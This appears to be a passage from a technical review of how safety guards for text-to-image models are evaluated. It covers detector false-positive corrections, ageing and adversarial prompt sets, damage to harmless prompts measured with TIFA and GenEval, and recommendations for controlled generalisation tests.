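Evidence from language models supports the warning. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and quantisation, using 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. For every pair, quality and safety changed in the same direction in some models and in opposite directions in others. Good writing from a quantised language model is therefore little evidence of its safety. Image models may behave differently, but a good FID or CLIP score after quantisation does not replace running the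 unsafe prompts again.

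## How detectors and test prompts affect the measured results

Repeating a safety test on a changed model measures how many images a detector flags, which can differ from how many are unsafe. Detectors are classifiers trained on certain kinds of images and harms, so the changes that weaken a guard can also weaken the detector used to score it. A guard can also score well while doing very little if the test prompts rarely lead the new model to produce unsafe images.

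### How Q16 and NudeNet decide

Xue and colleagues counted a picture as unsafe if NudeNet detected any body part on a list of unsafe ones with a confidence score of at least 0.6. A higher threshold would miss more nudity but raise fewer false alarms. NudeNet detects only body parts, so changing the threshold would not help it flag a picture of a stabbing.

Q16 has no threshold to set. It turns the similarities between the picture's CLIP embedding $v$ and the stored references $t_1,\dots,t_M$ into probabilities:

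$$\pi_j=\frac{\exp\big(100\cos(v,t_j)\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big(100\cos(v,t_l)\big)}.$$

The first reference stands for "safe". If any other reference has the highest probability, Q16 marks the picture as unsafe. The factor of 100 magnifies small differences, so with only two references, similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 become probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent. Q16 still reports only "safe" or "unsafe", so a borderline picture counts as much as an extreme one.

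Xue and colleagues count an image as flagged if either detector flags it, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. Suppose one detector has a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 6 per cent, and the other has rates of 70 and 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, the pair has a recall of $1-0.2\times0.3=94$ per cent and a false positive rate of $1-0.94\times0.95=10.7$ per cent. If they tend to err on the same images, the pair gains less recall, but neither rate can fall below the higher of the two detectors' individual rates.

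When few images are unsafe, adding a second detector produces more extra false alarms than extra catches. In a set of 10,000 images, 300 of them unsafe, the first detector alone would flag 240 unsafe and 582 safe images. The two together would flag 282 unsafe and about 1,040 safe images.

False alarms distort the prompt-level rate even more. If a detector has a false positive rate of 10 per cent and its errors are independent, then with ten images per prompt, 65 per cent of prompts would have at least one flagged image even if every image were safe. In practice, false alarms probably cluster on certain prompts, which would make the distortion smaller.

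### Correcting for a detector's errors

Alam and colleagues compared their detectors with human judgement. They had replaced Q16 with LLaVA-Guard because of doubts about Q16's reliability, so their check covers LLaVA-Guard and NudeNet, not the pair that Xue and colleagues used. Three people independently labelled 250 images as safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. The results were:

| Category | F1 | False positive rate | Unsafe images missed |
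|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.86 | 12% | 10% |
| Violence | 0.82 | 14% | 17% |
| Weapons | 0.88 | 10% | 8% |
| Brutality | 0.90 | 8% | 10% |
| Blood | 0.89 | 7% | 12% |
| Average | 0.87 | 10% | 11% |

These are good results for a classifier, but a false positive rate of 10 per cent is a serious problem when a guard has made unsafe images rare. Let $p$ be the true share of unsafe images, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. The observed share $q$ consists of correct flags and false alarms:

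$$q=rp+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

If the detectors flag 89 per cent of unsafe images ($r=0.89$) and 10 per cent of safe ones ($f=0.10$), an observed rate of 12 per cent implies a true rate of $0.02/0.79$, or about 2.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 images, about 25 would be unsafe, and the detectors would flag 22 or 23 of those. They would also flag about 97 safe images, so fewer than one in five flagged images would be unsafe.

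This estimate depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate, which is uncertain. The average scores imply that about 150 of the 250 images were safe, and with a sample of that size the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent. At 5 per cent, an observed unsafe rate of 12 per cent would mean a true rate of 8.3 per cent. At 12 per cent, the true rate would be zero, and above that the formula gives a negative number.

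These error rates do not necessarily apply to other studies either. The share of images that detectors flag always lies between their false positive rate and their recall. With Xue and colleagues' guard SafeDIG in place, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 7.98 per cent of the images that FLUX.1 Dev generated from sexual prompts, so their false positive rate on those images cannot have been 10 per cent.

### When the error rates change

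If the detector's error rates stay the same, comparing two observed rates correctly shows which is higher, though it may misstate the size of the difference. A guard that lowers the observed rate from 30 to 12 per cent seems to remove 60 per cent of unsafe images. After correction for the detector's errors, the rate falls from 25.3 to 2.5 per cent, a reduction of 90 per cent. The uncorrected rates understate the guard's effect because they include false alarms.

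A change of model can alter the errors too. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers made more mistakes when they turned photographs into oil paintings, and fine-tuning on paintings could have the same effect. The following hypothetical cases show the consequences for a test before and after fine-tuning:

| Case | Truly unsafe | Recall | False positive rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.5% | 89% | 10% | 12% |
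| After, with more unsafe images | 7.6% | 89% | 10% | 16% |
| After, with more false alarms | 2.5% | 89% | 14% | 16% |
| After, with more unsafe images and lower recall | 7.6% | 36% | 10% | 12% |

If the measured rate of unsafe images rises from 12 to 16 per cent, the true share may have tripled, or only the detector's accuracy may have changed. The true share could also triple while the measured rate stays at 12 per cent. A false positive rate of 14 per cent is realistic, since Alam and colleagues measured that rate for violence.

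One remedy is to have people label images from both models, but 150 safe images from each would leave an uncertainty of about seven percentage points in the difference between the false positive rates, too much to detect a change of four. It may be more efficient for people to check every flagged image and a random sample of the others. If the detector flagged 120 of 1,000 images, checking those 120 would remove the false alarms from the count, and the sample would give at least a rough estimate of how many unsafe images the detector missed.

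### Rare categories and blind spots

A detector can also miss an entire kind of harm. Xue and colleagues tested unguarded generators with 1,680 prompts from MM-SafetyBench, a collection that covers subjects such as fraud and legal advice. Q16 and NudeNet flagged very few images in some of the categories:

| Category | FLUX.1 Dev, prompt-level | FLUX.1 Dev, image-level | Qwen-Image, image-level |
|---|---|---|---|
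| Hate speech | 68.21% | 32.58% | 65.71% |
| Illegal activity | 48.94% | 19.07% | 61.65% |
| Financial advice | 26.99% | 4.43% | 15.15% |
| Economic harm | 20.00% | 2.87% | 18.20% |
| Legal opinion | 20.63% | 2.85% | 27.38% |

Xue and colleagues warn that low rates of unsafe images in niche, subjective categories may reflect gaps in the detectors' training rather than a safe model. It is also unclear what would make a picture of a legal opinion unsafe. Many requests in these categories may be harmful only as text, in which case the low rate is correct but does not measure how well the guard works.

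They also suggest that the flags in such categories come from general visual signs of harm that a guard could learn, but the flags could also be random false alarms. If they generated ten images per prompt here too, the legal prompts with at least one flagged image averaged about 1.4 flagged images, compared with 4.8 for hate speech. Scattered single flags could come from false alarms or from a model that rarely draws harmful pictures, and human labels would show which.

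### ImageGuard as an alternative detector

Training a detector on more kinds of harm is one way to close such gaps. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with 44 categories covering toxicity, privacy and fairness, and a detector called ImageGuard. They collected 68,000 generated and real images. For the harm categories, two people labelled each image, and a third joined when they disagreed. ImageGuard is a vision-language model fine-tuned on these labels, and its instructions include a definition of each category.

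The new data made most of the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the F1 score from 0.551 to 0.840, while extra attention layers and a second training loss raised it only to 0.860. On three outside datasets, the F1 scores were:

| Detector | UnsafeBench | MultiHeaded set | SMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageGuard | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.704 |
| GPT-4o | 0.555 | 0.625 | 0.521 |
| LLaVA-Guard | 0.537 | 0.530 | 0.666 |
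| MultiHeaded | 0.500 | 0.942 | 0.175 |
| SD_Filter | 0.320 | 0.358 | 0.263 |

MultiHeaded did very well on its own data and poorly elsewhere. ImageGuard was the most consistent, but it also scored lower here than on its own test images, where it scored 0.779 for toxicity and 0.875 for privacy even though it also had to name the right category. ImageGuard is a better detector for a broad test, but its errors would still need checking on each new model.

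In SPQR's human check, LLaVA-Guard and NudeNet together had an F1 score of 0.87 on images from SPQR's own five categories. Given LLaVA-Guard's scores of 0.53 to 0.67, this result may not hold for other images.

The choice of detector and prompts can change which guard looks better. Using ImageGuard and their own toxicity prompts, Li and colleagues found that 35.8 per cent of images were unsafe after erasure with ESD and 28.9 per cent with UCE. Using Q16 and a selection of I2P prompts, Suriyakumar and colleagues found the opposite order before fine-tuning, with 54.7 per cent for ESD and 64.9 per cent for UCE. Differences in how the two groups set up the erasures may also have contributed.

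ESD's effect in the ImageGuard test also depended heavily on the harm category. It reduced the unsafe rate from 60.9 to 27.3 per cent for sexual prompts, but only from 57.2 to 54.2 per cent for violent prompts.

### Prompt sets age

I2P dates from 2022, when Stable Diffusion was new, and later models respond to its prompts differently. *InGuard* (September 2026) compares I2P and four other prompt collections with RevGen, the InGuard developers' own test set. The developers ran the sexual prompts from each collection on five recent models and had Qwen3.7-Plus, a vision-language model, judge the images.

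For three of the collections, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with NudeNet as the detector. Without a guard, the shares of images flagged as sexual were:

| Prompt set | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Five recent models |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 34.3% | 3.2–16.5% |
| MMA | 80.4% | 1.2–25.5% |
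| Ring-A-Bell | 98.1% | 44.8–60.3% |
| T2ISafety | – | 3.0–19.2% |
| Six-CD | – | 11.2–55.3% |
| RevGen | – | 30.5–76.9% |

Without a guard, about 97 per cent of the images FLUX.2-klein generates from I2P prompts are free of sexual content. A low rate of sexual content on this set can therefore make a guard look more effective than it is. Any reduction is also hard to measure, because a detector with a false positive rate of only 3 per cent could produce nearly all the flags.

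The age of a prompt set only partly explains its results. Ring-A-Bell optimised its prompts against early versions of Stable Diffusion, yet they still produced sexual images about half the time. On FLUX.2-klein they did so more often than RevGen's prompts (52.8 against 30.5 per cent). T2ISafety is newer than Ring-A-Bell, but its prompts produced far fewer sexual images. How explicitly and reliably a prompt specifies harmful content seems to matter at least as much as its age.

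The two columns also come from different detectors, which could explain some of the fall. Xue and colleagues used Q16 and NudeNet and measured an image-level rate of 26.4 per cent for sexual I2P prompts on Qwen-Image. *InGuard* reports 4.3 per cent for Qwen-Image-2512. The model versions and samples differ, but one detector may also flag only explicit pornography as sexual while another flags any exposed skin. To measure ageing properly, researchers would have to judge images from old and new models with the same detector.

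RevGen's images are more varied than Ring-A-Bell's on all five models, so a guard can't do well by suppressing one narrow kind of picture. RevGen also includes harmless prompts close to the forbidden ones, such as one for a round blue robot animal that resembles the protected character Doraemon.

The team that built RevGen also built InGuard and trained InGuard on prompts of the same kind, so InGuard's safety rates need confirmation on prompts from another source. RevGen may well be a good test of other guards.

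### Measuring damage to harmless prompts

A guard can lower its rate of unsafe images by making every image worse, so a safety score means little without a test on harmless prompts. Most studies use FID and CLIPScore for this test. Yousaf and colleagues argue that these measures miss errors in detail, such as two vases when the prompt specified three.

Yousaf and colleagues tested eight existing guards on TIFA, a set of 4,081 prompts with 25,829 questions about what the pictures should show. A vision-language model answers the questions from the generated pictures, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. They also used GenEval, which checks whether a model draws the requested objects in the right number and colour. The table below gives most of their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column is the average unsafe rate over five sets of sexual prompts, four of them adversarial.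 SAGE is their own method.

| Guard | TIFA | GenEval | CLIPScore | FID (lower is better) | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 73.9 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5% |
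| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |

DES retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards a distant safe target. It improved FID and lowered CLIPScore by only one point, but its TIFA score fell by 6.2 per cent. On questions about food, TIFA fell by 13 points, from 84.1 to 71.1, although DES was meant to remove sexual content. CLIPScore was about the same for food as for categories whose TIFA scores had hardly fallen.

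FID performs poorly in this comparison because it ranks DES above the unguarded model and AdvUnlearn above Safe Latent Diffusion. CLIPScore performs better than the paper's title suggests, ranking the guards in the same order as TIFA except for a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion. However, CLIPScore does not show how large the loss is or which subjects it affects.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder. They measured the spread of harmless prompts' embeddings (the average squared distance from their mean) and divided it by the spread in the original encoder. For DES, the ratio was 0.80 overall and 0.68 for food. When embeddings are closer together, the denoiser has less information to distinguish a bowl of soup from a plate of pasta. Across TIFA's categories, a smaller spread went with a larger loss (correlation −0.86).

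SAGE provides a more direct test than the correlation over eleven categories, which would be modest evidence by itself. It adds two terms to DES's training, one that penalises loss of spread and one that preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The spread ratio rose to 0.96 and most of the drop in TIFA score disappeared, while the unsafe rate hardly changed. SAGE did less well when refitted to Stable Diffusion 2.1, with a TIFA score 3.4 points below the original model's and an average unsafe rate of 12.2 per cent.

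TIFA is an imperfect test of whether a guard damages harmless images. The model that answers its questions can be wrong, and even the unguarded generator's images fail almost a quarter of them. Its prompts also mostly describe everyday scenes, so a guard could leave the TIFA score unchanged and still ruin a picture of a boxer resting between rounds. A test for damage should also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

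### What to hold fixed and what to report

A test of generalisation should change one thing at a time. What has to stay the same depends on the shift:

| Shift under test | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Prompt shift | Harm categories, generator, guard and threshold |
| Category shift | Generator, guard, threshold and way of writing prompts |
| Model-state shift | Prompts, guard and threshold |

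Researchers who refit the guard or give it examples of the new harm should report results from before and after that change. In every case, the image size, sampler, number of steps and number of images per prompt should stay the same, unless one of them is the change under test. If the model's design allows it, each prompt should also start from the same noise before and after the change.

Researchers should keep the detector and its threshold fixed, but measure the detector's errors again under each condition. They should also report the rate of harmful output without the guard on the same prompts, because a guarded rate of 5 per cent is a large reduction from 60 per cent but a small one from 6 per cent. They should report image-level and prompt-level rates separately for each category, along with the false positive rate on safety-adjacent prompts.

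The uncertainty in a measured rate should be based on the number of prompts, since ten images from one prompt are not ten independent tests. A simple method is to resample the prompts with replacement many times, keeping each prompt's images together, and recalculate the rate each time. Xue and colleagues describe a related procedure that draws 25 prompts at a time and records the highest share of unsafe images for any of them. That shows how bad the worst prompts are, but not the uncertainty in the average rate. Neither procedure accounts for variation between training runs, so a guard that involves training also needs to be trained and tested with several random seeds.
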